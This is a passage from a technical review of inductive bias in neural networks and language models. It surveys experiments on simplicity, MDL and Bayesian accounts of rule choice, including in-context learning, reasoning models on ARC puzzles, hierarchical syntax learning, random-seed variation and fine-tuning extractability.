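where π(θ) is the prior over the settings. Only settings close to the best-fitting one, θ̂, contribute much to this average. With n observations, the data determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, so the good settings fill a fraction of about n^(−1/2) of the range for each parameter. For k parameters the fraction is about n^(−k/2). Taking logarithms gives

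log P(D | M) ≈ log P(D | θ̂, M) − (k/2) log n.

The first term measures how well the family can fit the data, and the second is a penalty for its adjustable parameters.

With two possible symbols, an order-1 chain has 2 free parameters, one probability for each previous symbol. An order-3 chain has 8, one for each combination of the three previous symbols. After 300 symbols, the penalties are (2/2) log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits and (8/2) log₂ 300 = 32.9 bits, a difference of nearly 25 bits in favour of order 1.

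The formula leaves out terms that do not grow with n, and these are large for a sequence of only 300 symbols. Each combination of three symbols occurs only about 37 times, and the order-3 family gains a few bits by fitting chance patterns. If the symbols are fair coin flips and every table of probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the exact calculation gives order 1 an advantage of about 8 bits on average, or roughly 200 to one. The preference is still clear, but much weaker than the formula gives.

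When the older symbols do matter, the order-3 family scores better once the sequence is long enough. For example, if using them saves 0.1 bits per symbol, it saves 100 bits over 1,000 symbols, which is more than the 30-bit difference in penalties.

More data that fit both the 20-bit and 60-bit rules left the odds between them unchanged. Here, more data that fit both families increase the odds in favour of the simpler one, because an order-3 family spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. This is MacKay's argument about flexible and rigid models, and it can't be used to choose between plus and quus.

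A second experiment by Deora and colleagues is closer to a separating test. The transformer had to predict a weighted sum of an input's d features, and in half of the tasks only the first d/2 features mattered. With 20 features and 15 examples, one set of weights on the first ten features can fit the examples exactly, but so can infinitely many sets of weights on all twenty, and these solutions give different predictions for new inputs. When the first ten features had produced the data, the transformer's predictions were closer to the ten-feature solution than to the standard twenty-feature one. This is again the right choice in Bayesian terms. Ten weights can't usually match fifteen arbitrary numbers, so an exact fit would be very unlikely if the other features mattered.

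### The preference depends on the training tasks

When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, the preference for the lower order disappeared, and the transformers made order-3 predictions even on sequences from order-1 chains. The regression experiment gave a similar result. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce this kind of Occam's razor. The training data also has to include simple tasks, though not many. The transformer learned the order-1 method even when order-1 chains made up only a tenth of its training sequences.

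Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, also describe in-context prediction as Bayesian inference, with the training data supplying the prior over possible sources of the text. They trained a transformer only on sequences from small random programs, with a new program for every sequence and no human language. After reading a million bytes of Wikipedia in any of six languages, the transformer needed 0.9 to 2.4 bits to encode each further byte, compared with 8 bits for guessing.

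Such a preference can differ greatly from a preference for short programs. After a million symbols, the same model predicted the Rudin–Shapiro sequence with a loss of 0.04 bits per symbol. Each term of that sequence depends on how often two ones appear side by side in the binary form of its position. On the binary digits of pi, which a short program can print, the model never did better than guessing.

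In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on artificial languages with known grammars. In-context learning worked better with some sets of tokens than with others, while fine-tuning was robust to the choice of tokens. Replacing the tokens doesn't change the grammar's length, so length can't explain the difference.

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose training tasks are not public. Each example in the prompt was a string of five to seven bits with a label that fit two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three other bits. In 11010, the first bit is 1, and so is the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. GPT-4 then had to label a final string on which the rules disagreed, such as 10101, where copying gives 1 and the majority gives 0. Across 50 prompts per setting, its answers followed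 the copying rule. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

This experiment provides direct evidence about rule choice in a large pretrained model, but it tests only one pair of rules. Copying one bit is simpler than a three-bit majority by almost any measure, so the result can't show which measure matters. The first bit may also stand out because of its position.

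### Familiar rules and shorter ones

A better test would make the familiar rule longer than its rival. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this in effect in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, though they aimed to find out which features GPT-3 uses. A prompt contained 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, the texts labelled 1 were all positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews. The model's labels for positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews then showed whether it used sentiment or topic.

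In tests, the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, generally classified reviews by sentiment. They did so even when the other feature that fit the examples was the review's length or whether it ended in an exclamation mark. Program length in an ordinary programming language would have predicted the opposite choice, because checking for an exclamation mark takes one line of code, while judging sentiment from raw text takes a far longer program.

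"Positive" is probably a short word in the language GPT-3 has learned. But as with people, researchers can use this to predict a choice only if they identify the basic terms before the test.

The two models differed on sentence-pair tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features, such as whether the sentences shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning. On comments labelled for toxicity, neither model had a clear preference. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have been trained further on similar tasks. If so, further training can change which rule a model follows when given the same prompt.

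The experimenters then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature. Without intervention, text-davinci-002 followed it on 30.5 per cent of the test cases. An instruction naming the feature, or labels such as "short" and "long" in place of 0 and 1, raised this to about 55 per cent. Adding an explanation to each example raised it to 64 per cent, and using examples that fit only the intended rule raised it to 52 per cent. An ideal learner choosing between two exact rules would drop either one at its first counterexample, so the model was not simply eliminating rules that failed.

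In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues reported prompting Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, with ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates an arithmetic expression. Every expression contained two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. The examples fit the intended rule, "ask for whatever is unknown, then answer", but also "ask at least one question, then answer". On expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher produced questions requesting the right values. When there were no unknowns, it produced a needless question before giving the result.

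Simplicity does not explain this case well. Neither rule is obviously shorter than the other, and a third rule, "always ask two questions", is at least as short as either but would have failed when there were one or three unknowns. The prompt contained no example of a computer answering straight away. A prompt writer who thought to include a single example without unknowns would have ruled out the unintended rule.

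### A benchmark for Occam's razor

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to explain observations and scored how economical the explanations were. The problems use invented categories arranged in a tree, but the paper's example uses familiar animals. Suppose that rats and squirrels are rodents, and that several individual rats and squirrels are mammals. The single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" explains every observation. The pair "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" does too, but only the single hypothesis implies that beavers, which are also rodents, are mammals.

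An answer has *weak accuracy* if it explains all the observations and *strong accuracy* if it matches the simplest set of hypotheses. Sun and Saparov also compute a quality score:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest set),

where a use is one appearance in the derivation of an observation. In one of their examples, the simplest set has three hypotheses with nine uses, an average of 3. A model that proposes five hypotheses with ten uses has an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3. Repeating the observations as hypotheses would also explain them, but each would have only one use, so the quality would be 1/3. An answer that fails to explain everything scores 0.

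All models exceeded 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy with a single hidden hypothesis and the shallowest tree. With several hidden hypotheses, adding one level to the tree brought every model except GPT-4o below 50 per cent. In the deepest trees, all models explained the observations at least 20 per cent of the time, but very few answers matched the simplest set of hypotheses. Some models reversed the direction of a hypothesis, as in "all mammals are cats", and others repeated observations or ignored the tree. Eight solved problems of the same depth helped in deeper trees, but eight shallow ones made no significant difference.

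These results are evidence against the idea that language models generally find the shortest explanation, but weaker evidence about which explanations they prefer. A model that lists rats and squirrels separately may have failed to notice that both are rodents, much as people who miss a simple rule may never have thought of it. The longer explanation is also more cautious, because it makes no claim about other rodents, such as beavers. The benchmark counts this caution as a fault, although the observations don't show that it is wrong.

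### What reasoning before answering changes

All these prompts can also be used with *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can propose a rule, check it against the examples and replace it. In Sun and Saparov's tests, the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 70B on all three scores. Reasoning helped them more with finding explanations that work than with finding the simplest ones. On shallow trees they often explained nearly all the observations but found the simplest set less often, and this gap remained with every prompting method.

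Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning could make models worse at inferring hidden rules. They showed eight models transcripts of games and asked them to state the rules. The chess transcripts included special rules, such as one letting a piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one of these special rules, the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 per cent, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25. On ordinary rules, most models exceeded 90 per cent. Jin and colleagues attribute the lower scores to accumulated errors, because a badly chosen sub-question or a wrong intermediate answer can misdirect all the later steps.

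The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because three of the four reasoning models were small. Two had 32 billion parameters and the third was a "mini" version. The scores also measure agreement with the experimenters' rule. A piece could appear as few as three times in a transcript, and three moves fit many rules. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been different rules that also fit the moves, and these would reflect the model's choice of rule more than its ability.

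Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to solve puzzles from ConceptARC and state their rule for each one. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver applies the same transformation to a new grid. The puzzles illustrate simple concepts such as "inside" or "above". In over 90 per cent of the cases checked, the grid a model produced followed from its stated rule.

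In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person described the rule in almost those words. Claude Sonnet 4 read the colours as numbers and gave a much longer rule: find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule also fit the examples and gave the correct answer for the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule instead removed shapes according to their size and colour number. It also fit the examples, but it gave the wrong grid.

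With text input, Python tools and a medium amount of reasoning, about 27 per cent of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct grids. People also saw the grids as pictures, while the models read them as tables of digits. Sorting colours by number is obvious with a table of digits but makes no sense in a picture, so the format probably changed which rules were easy to find.

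Raising o3's reasoning setting from low to medium increased its accuracy on text input from 68 to 77 per cent, and it stated correct rules more often. But when each model attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, its three rules received the same classification in only 54 to 56 per cent of the cases that could be compared. One run is therefore poor evidence about which rule a reasoning model will use on a particular puzzle.

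It is less clear how reasoning affects the range of rules a model considers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a model of human learning that proposes several rules and checks them as code. They left out reasoning models, arguing that training for a single highly rewarded answer makes a model less suited to suggesting many plausible rules. Without the checking procedure, language models neither solved the list-transformation problems nor matched people's answers. So explicitly comparing rules can help even when a model's first guesses are unreliable, but it is unclear whether ordinary reasoning includes such a comparison.

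A separating test with more cases is harder for an unintended rule to pass. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and checked by hand that three examples were enough to identify the rule. The best open-weight reasoning model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63 per cent chance on each grid would solve all ten only about 1 per cent of the time. Qwen's successes therefore cluster in particular puzzles, as one would expect if it finds a fully working rule for some of them. On the other puzzles, solving only some of the grids could mean that the model followed a different rule or that it made mistakes in applying the right one. Distinguishing the two would require knowing the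 rule behind each answer.

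## Networks trained from scratch on data that fits two rules

When GPT-4 follows one rule rather than another, the cause may be training examples that no outside experimenter has seen. Experimenters who train a network from random weights know all of its training data. They can also remove one kind of sentence and train again, and repeat the run with another random seed. But most of these experiments use small networks and artificial languages.

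### Turning a statement into a question

The most studied case is the English yes/no question, which moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" or "can" to the front of the sentence. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, illustrate it with walruses:

| | Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
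| **Test** | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the *hierarchical rule* moves the main clause's auxiliary. In the training sentence, the main clause's auxiliary comes first, so both rules give the same result. In the test sentence, the auxiliary in the relative clause "who doesn't sing" comes first, so only the hierarchical rule gives correct English.

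Linguists have long used this example to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. According to the review in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 0.1 per cent of the sentences that adults address to children could distinguish the two rules. Yet children from about four and a half consistently use the hierarchical one. The linear rule also looks simpler, since it only requires finding the first auxiliary. Several early studies found that networks without a built-in tree structure learned the linear rule. In 2023, however, Murty and colleagues reported that transformers could switch to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had stopped making errors on the training data.

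### What the network has to predict

Ahuja and colleagues suspected that the earlier studies disagreed because they had trained their networks to predict different things, so they compared five training objectives. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word of both the statement and the question. The other four train it to predict only the question, the auxiliary that moves, or words blanked out of the question.

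Almost all the networks were nearly perfect on new sentences like those in training. On the test that separates the two rules, the networks trained by language modelling chose the main clause's auxiliary 76 per cent of the time, averaged over five seeds. Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth and width of the networks trained on the other objectives, but the best average was 60 per cent. A 12-layer network trained to predict the question word by word achieved this, and three of its five runs were perfect. Language modelling was also the only objective that did well on all four other grammar tasks.

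A network can contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of a network's *attention heads*, the components that let one position in a text draw on others, and left its other weights unchanged. The network was early in training and gave the hierarchical answer on 30 per cent of the test sentences. It gave that answer every time with one set of heads off and never with another set off, though in the second case it still made no errors on sentences like those in the training data. The same procedure found neither behaviour in untrained networks. Both subnetworks were still present at the end of training, even though the whole network had moved towards the hierarchical rule. The linear subnetwork disappeared only when the training data included examples that contradicted it. The separating test therefore shows which rule controls the output, but the other rule may still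 be present.

### Comparing grammars by length

To explain the preference, Ahuja and colleagues compared the lengths of grammars that could have produced the data. They used a simpler task, in which a verb must agree with a noun. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("my zebra by the yaks swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("my zebra by the yaks swim"). They wrote a grammar for each rule and trained transformers on two data sets, one with 120 sentence patterns and one with 12, using only patterns that both grammars allow.

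They also included two extreme grammars. One simply lists the patterns, and the other lets any kind of word follow any other. The table converts their results to bits, so the total is the length that MDL minimises:

| Grammar | Length of grammar | Length of 120 patterns, given grammar | Total for 120 patterns | Total for 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 529 | 922 | 1,451 | 293 |
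| Linear | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 317 |
| List of patterns | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 449 |
| Any word after any other | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 248 |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar has the smallest total. The linear grammar fits the data slightly better, so the hierarchical grammar's advantage comes entirely from being shorter, with 38 production rules against 63. With 12 patterns, neither grammar has the smallest total, because there is too little data to offset the length of any real grammar. In line with these totals, the transformers trained on 120 patterns followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly on the separating test, while those trained on 12 followed it about 50 per cent of the time, showing no preference.

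This result is more convincing because Ahuja and colleagues took their measure of grammars from a 2011 study of how people might learn syntax, rather than choosing one to match the outcome, and because the ranking held for all 49 settings of the prior that they tried. But the grammars were handwritten and may not have been the shortest possible. When a search program shortened both grammars, the hierarchical grammar's advantage on the larger data set fell from 331 bits to 97. On the smaller data set, the shortened version of the hierarchical grammar no longer followed the hierarchical rule.

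The evidence also comes from only two data sets, which differ in variety as well as in which grammar is shortest, and a network that sees only 12 patterns may memorise them. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, which is fair. To show that MDL predicts the choice, someone would have to calculate the description lengths for several new data sets and say in advance which will produce hierarchical networks.

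Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, come closer to this kind of test. They derive from MDL that a learner should move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature as its training data grow, once the complex feature saves more bits in describing the data than it adds to the description of the rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks went through the same sequence of features as an optimal compressor. This supports MDL where the shortcut makes some errors in training, but it doesn't help with walruses, because the linear rule makes no errors there.

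### Sentences that tip the choice

Questions make up half of the training data in these experiments. In the other half, the network reads a statement and repeats it. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that these copied statements largely determine which question rule a network learns.

Whether the networks learn the hierarchical rule depends on where the relative clause stands in the statements they copy. In a *centre-embedded* sentence, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the clause separates the subject from its verb. In a *right-branching* sentence, it comes at the end. Qin and colleagues kept the ambiguous questions fixed, changed the copied statements, and trained 50 networks on each version. The networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when every copied statement was centre-embedded, and all 50 failed to learn it when none was.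 A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar result without any copying.

This is probably because a language model also has to predict the statements. To predict "does" rather than "do" after "who doesn't sing", it must base its prediction on the subject, "walrus", however many words come in between. In a right-branching sentence, the subject is right next to its verb, so a rule about neighbouring words is enough. This may also be why language modelling worked best in Ahuja and colleagues' comparison, since a network scored only on the question never has to predict the statement.

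An MDL learner could behave in the same way. The questions fit both rules equally well, but the learner must also encode the copied statements, and a grammar with nested clauses shortens that encoding. Once the learner has that grammar, the hierarchical question rule adds little to the total description length, so the training data as a whole can favour that rule.

Description length is worse at explaining the effects of very small changes to the training data. When Qin and colleagues made just 1 per cent of the copied statements right-branching (500 out of 50,000), networks became much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Either grammar can produce right-branching sentences, so 500 of them should barely change how the two grammars' description lengths compare. Networks consistently followed the linear rule when 99 per cent of the copied statements were right-branching and the rest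 were centre-embedded. When right-branching statements replaced that last 1 per cent too, networks learned no rule and scored about 25 per cent, the same as guessing among four auxiliaries. Centre-embedded statements usually favour the hierarchical rule, but here a few hundred of them had helped networks settle on the linear one.

Qin and colleagues explain this by the variety of the data, measured as the number of different sentence structures. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than 5 structures, networks memorised them. These networks applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had copied and to similar ones, and guessed on the rest. Between about 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, nearly all runs settled on the hierarchical rule. Networks trained on the 99 per cent mixture went through the same three stages, but with enough variety they settled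 on the linear rule. Variety therefore affects whether a network learns a general rule, and the proportion of centre-embedded sentences affects which rule it learns.

Models trained on natural text show weaker preferences. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small language models on English Wikipedia after removing the sentences that show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. Given pairs like "Dogs on the donkey play" and "Dogs on the donkey plays", the models preferred the correct sentence 56 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. When an earlier stage of training included the kind of sentence that had been removed, the score rose to 61 per cent. When that earlier stage was in German, Russian or Japanese, including such sentences added less than 2 points. The clear preferences in the artificial languages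 may therefore depend on how regular and repetitive those languages are.

### The same data with different random seeds

Qin and colleagues' repeated runs also show how much the random seed affects which rule a network learns. None of the networks made errors on sentences like those in training, and their training losses followed similar curves. On the separating test, every run that had settled scored either 0 or 100 per cent. With some mixtures, such as one in which 10 per cent of the copied statements were right-branching, some settled runs scored 0 and others 100. Other runs kept swinging between the rules until training stopped.

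On the original data, all the runs followed the linear rule when the training loss levelled off, and they began to differ from one another only later. A researcher who had stopped training at that point would have concluded that these networks always learn the linear rule.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined 79 networks that were trained on the question task and differed essentially only in their random seed. Their reported figures imply that 53 of the networks leaned towards the hierarchical rule and 26 towards the linear one.

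This is a serious problem for any account in which simplicity alone determines the rule. Each rule's length is the same for every seed, so a learner that always adopted the shorter rule would have produced the same rule in all 79 networks. If a learner instead adopted each rule with a probability proportional to 2 to the minus its length in bits, a split of 53 to 26 would mean that the lengths differ by about one bit. Ahuja and colleagues' shortened grammars differ by 97 bits, though for a different task, and a gap of that size would make the longer rule too rare to observe. Either the two rules are almost equally simple by the measure that matters for the networks, or something else decides between them in each run. Qin and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that the grammar comparison doesn't explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule late.

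An account based on the parameter-function map better explains why seeds differ. If training resembles drawing a network at random from those that fit the data, different seeds should sometimes give different rules, and each rule should appear in proportion to the share of weight space it occupies. But the map then gives only the probability of each rule, and nobody has measured those probabilities for the question task. The account also leaves out the order of the examples, which is not part of the map. In a second set of networks that Li and colleagues trained to judge brackets, changing only the order of the examples altered the choice of rule about as much as changing only the starting weights. Either change could move the result of the separating test by more than 90 percentage points.

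The random seed matters more in some settings than in others. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports repeated training runs on parity rules. On an easier version, the runs learned the rule at almost the same time. On a harder version, close to the limit of what the networks could learn, two of three runs of one architecture learned the rule, while the third fell short and began to memorise its examples. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, too, the runs differed most when the data partly favoured each rule. A few runs may therefore be enough when the data clearly favour one rule, but experimenters need dozens when they don't.

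### Continuing a string that already breaks a rule

Another kind of separating test uses training data that always fits two rules. Every string in the language aⁿbⁿ consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, so it obeys a number rule (as many a's as b's) and an order rule (a's before b's). *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on such strings and then gave them beginnings like bbaab, which already break the order rule. A network can still satisfy the number rule by adding one a, which the paper calls *rule extrapolation*.

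They tested six artificial languages on several architectures. The table shows, for four of the languages, how often the completed string obeyed the rule that could still be satisfied. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Mamba is a newer design that also reads in sequence.

| Language | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
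| a's, then equally many b's | 66% | 38% | 30% | 15% |
| a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's | 19% | 7% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Two kinds of bracket, correctly nested | 98% | 54% | 64% | 13% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 7% | 100% | 96% | 50% |

These figures are averages over five seeds of the best accuracy each network reached during training, so they somewhat overstate how well the networks did. On aⁿbⁿ, all three architectures followed both rules perfectly when the beginning was normal. The transformer fitted the training language slightly worse than the other two, but it kept the numbers equal far more often once the order was broken. How well a network fits its data is therefore a poor guide to which of the rules it will keep. The transformer's 7 per cent in the last row is apparently because it had not learned to count in twos, since it did badly on normal strings of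 that language too.

Mészáros and colleagues also ask what an ideal learner should do with a broken beginning. They adapt the Solomonoff prior by treating each possible explanation pᵢ as a complete set of instructions for continuing any text, including texts that never occur in training. The prediction for the next symbol x after a prompt, given training data D, is

P(x | prompt, D) = Σ w(pᵢ | D) × pᵢ(x | prompt), where w(pᵢ | D) is proportional to 2^(−K(pᵢ)) × pᵢ(D).

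The training data set the weights, and the prompt doesn't change them. If the prompt counted as further data, bbaab would eliminate every explanation under which such a string is impossible, including the one that produced the training strings. Because it doesn't count, explanations that agree on all the training strings but differ on bbaab keep the same relative weights however large D becomes. The Solomonoff prior's usual guarantee, that the initial choice of weights eventually stops mattering, therefore doesn't apply, and in this model simplicity always determines what happens after a broken rule.

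The model is uncomputable, and Mészáros and colleagues do not calculate what it predicts for bbaab. They support it with evidence of how a transformer learned aⁿbⁿ. The transformer first gave most of its probability to strings with the a's before the b's, then narrowed this to those with equal numbers of each. Mészáros and colleagues argue that it learned the order rule first because that rule is simpler to generate.

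An equally good explanation is that the order rule excludes more strings, so learning it first lowers the loss more. Of the 256 strings of eight a's and b's, only 9 have all the a's before all the b's, while 70 have equal numbers of each. The order rule is also local, because a network can follow it by checking whether the previous symbol was a b. Telling these explanations apart would require a language in which the simpler rule excludes fewer strings.

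### A false rule of increasing length

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) designed an experiment to vary the length of a rule directly. Transformers were trained on mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so no single rule fits all the data. The experiment tests which answer the model gives more probability when both are equally common. If models favour what they can compress, they should give a wrong answer less probability when the rule that produces it is longer.

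The usual measure is *pair accuracy*, the proportion of problems on which a model finds the correct solution more probable than one particular wrong one. Krestnikov shows that it is biased. Suppose a model just reproduces the frequencies in its data, and the errors can take ten forms. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong form about 5 per cent, so it wins every comparison without preferring the truth. Krestnikov therefore measures the correct answer's share against all the wrong forms together:

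share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers].

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure, however many forms the errors take. When the errors were random, the largest main model (86 million parameters) scored 59 per cent, although its pair accuracy was 87 per cent. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it scored 49 per cent, so it had no preference for the correct answers.

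The direct test of length is a ladder of false rules. In place of the product a × b, the rule gives

a × b + T[|a| mod L],

where T is a fixed table of L numbers. With L = 1, every product is wrong by the same amount. With L = 4, the false answer to 7 × 6 is 42 plus entry 3 of the table, because 7 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Raising L makes the rule longer but changes little else about the task.

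| Correct answer's share (86 million parameters) | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 16 | L = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the one wrong answer in the data | 56% | 61% | 67% | 72% |
| Against every wrong answer the table could give | 56% | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The first row is misleading, though it matches what the description-length account predicts. A model that hasn't learned which table entry goes with which problem spreads its probability over all the entries, so each wrong answer gets less. The second row adds the wrong answers' probabilities together, and the correct answer's share doesn't rise. Krestnikov made a similar mistake in the first version of the paper, which used pair accuracy to argue that competing false rules are harder to compress. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, but the correct answer's share stayed at 48 per cent. The revised paper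 withdraws the claim.

A further experiment suggests that the choice depends on how predictable the wrong answers are. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the training data picked one for each problem. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 55 per cent both when the pick was random and when it followed a short fixed formula that the models failed to learn. The share fell to 43 per cent when the pick depended on a single visible digit, which the models could learn. The last figure is hard to interpret because the models may only have become less sure of their arithmetic. They still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer that the rule picked.

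The ladder counts against the idea that a model penalises a false rule in proportion to its length, but it counts less against MDL itself. An ideal MDL learner with enough data would store the table once and then give the true and false answers equal probability because they are equally common, which is roughly what the second row shows. But then a rule's length affects only whether a learner picks it up, and a network may never find a rule even if it is short when written down.

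### Predicting the rule from a network's attention

All the tests so far show which rule a network learned by giving it cases where the rules differ. Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule without such cases, by looking inside the network while it processed examples like those it was trained on.

Li and colleagues' main task was to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. Every training string obeyed both rules or neither. The test that separated the rules used strings such as `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, several seeds, and different amounts of *weight decay*, which pulls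 weights towards zero during training.

One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay moved one- and three-layer networks towards the counting rule but two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. If weight decay favours simple solutions, as researchers often assume, then which rule is simpler depends on the network's depth.

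On new kinds of strings, some networks followed a rule that didn't fit the training data. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 classified a test string as valid whenever it began with an opening bracket. That rule gets half of the invalid training strings wrong, yet these networks were almost perfect on strings like those in the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

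To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, clearly separate the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all the others. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had such a head on strings like those in training, 96 per cent leaned towards nesting in the test that separates the two rules. About a third of the nesting networks had no such head.

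On the question task, they looked for heads that focus on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the networks with such a head, 76 per cent leaned towards the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 networks without one, or 40 per cent. The figure for all the networks was 67 per cent. Having the head makes a network considerably more likely to lean towards the hierarchical rule, but far from certain to do so.

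Li and colleagues also tested the bracket predictions on held-back networks. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Predictions based on the attention heads scored 85 per cent. Predictions based only on depth, width and weight decay scored 95 per cent when the method had already seen other networks with the same settings. On settings it had not seen, they scored 54 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for predictions based on the attention heads.

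The heads can predict a network's behaviour without causing it. When Li and colleagues forced every head in a bracket network to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of predictive head became worse at nesting, but networks with the more common type became better at it. Doing the same to the predictive heads in the question networks changed almost nothing. This makes the method hard to apply to a new system. If a head only accompanies a rule, researchers can treat it as a sign of that rule only after finding it in many networks whose rule is already known. Li and colleagues could train hundreds of small networks to check this. They also knew both candidate rules beforehand, so they knew which patterns of attention to look for.

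## Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already represents many features, whereas a network trained from scratch has to build every feature it uses from random weights. A rule that would take a long program to write from scratch may therefore need only a small adjustment to the pretrained model. For example, a pretrained language model already computes something close to the sentiment of a film review, and fine-tuning only has to connect it to the output.

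*Conditional* Kolmogorov complexity describes this difference. K(f | M) is the length of the shortest program that computes the rule f when the program can call the pretrained model M. Suppose, hypothetically, that judging sentiment takes 100,000 bits without M and 30 bits with it, while checking for an exclamation mark takes 40 bits either way. A learner that weights each rule by 2 to the minus its length would overwhelmingly prefer the exclamation mark rule without M, but would favour sentiment by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, to one with M. Pretraining therefore changes which rule is simpler, as the choice of programming language did for green and grue. Nobody can compute K(f | M), so researchers have looked for measurable substitutes.

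### Extractability

An early substitute was *extractability*, or how easily a feature can be read out of a pretrained model's internal representations. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues measured it with the prequential code, which counts the bits needed to send labels that state whether the feature is present. If the model picks up the feature after a few examples, it predicts the later labels well, and those labels take few bits to send. A short code therefore means high extractability.

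They first tried this on a small network without pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2, and its labels took about 400 bits to send. When the true rule was "contains a 1", whose labels took 290 bits, the network stopped making errors once 0.1 per cent of its examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the true rule was "the first number equals the last", whose labels took nearly 400,000 bits, the network kept using the spurious feature even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

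Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of true and spurious features. The easier the true feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the less counter-evidence the models needed to use the true feature (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2). When the true feature was the easier of the two, models used it even if both features fit every training example. Extractability and training evidence together predicted which feature a model would use, but the study did not establish that extractability was the cause.

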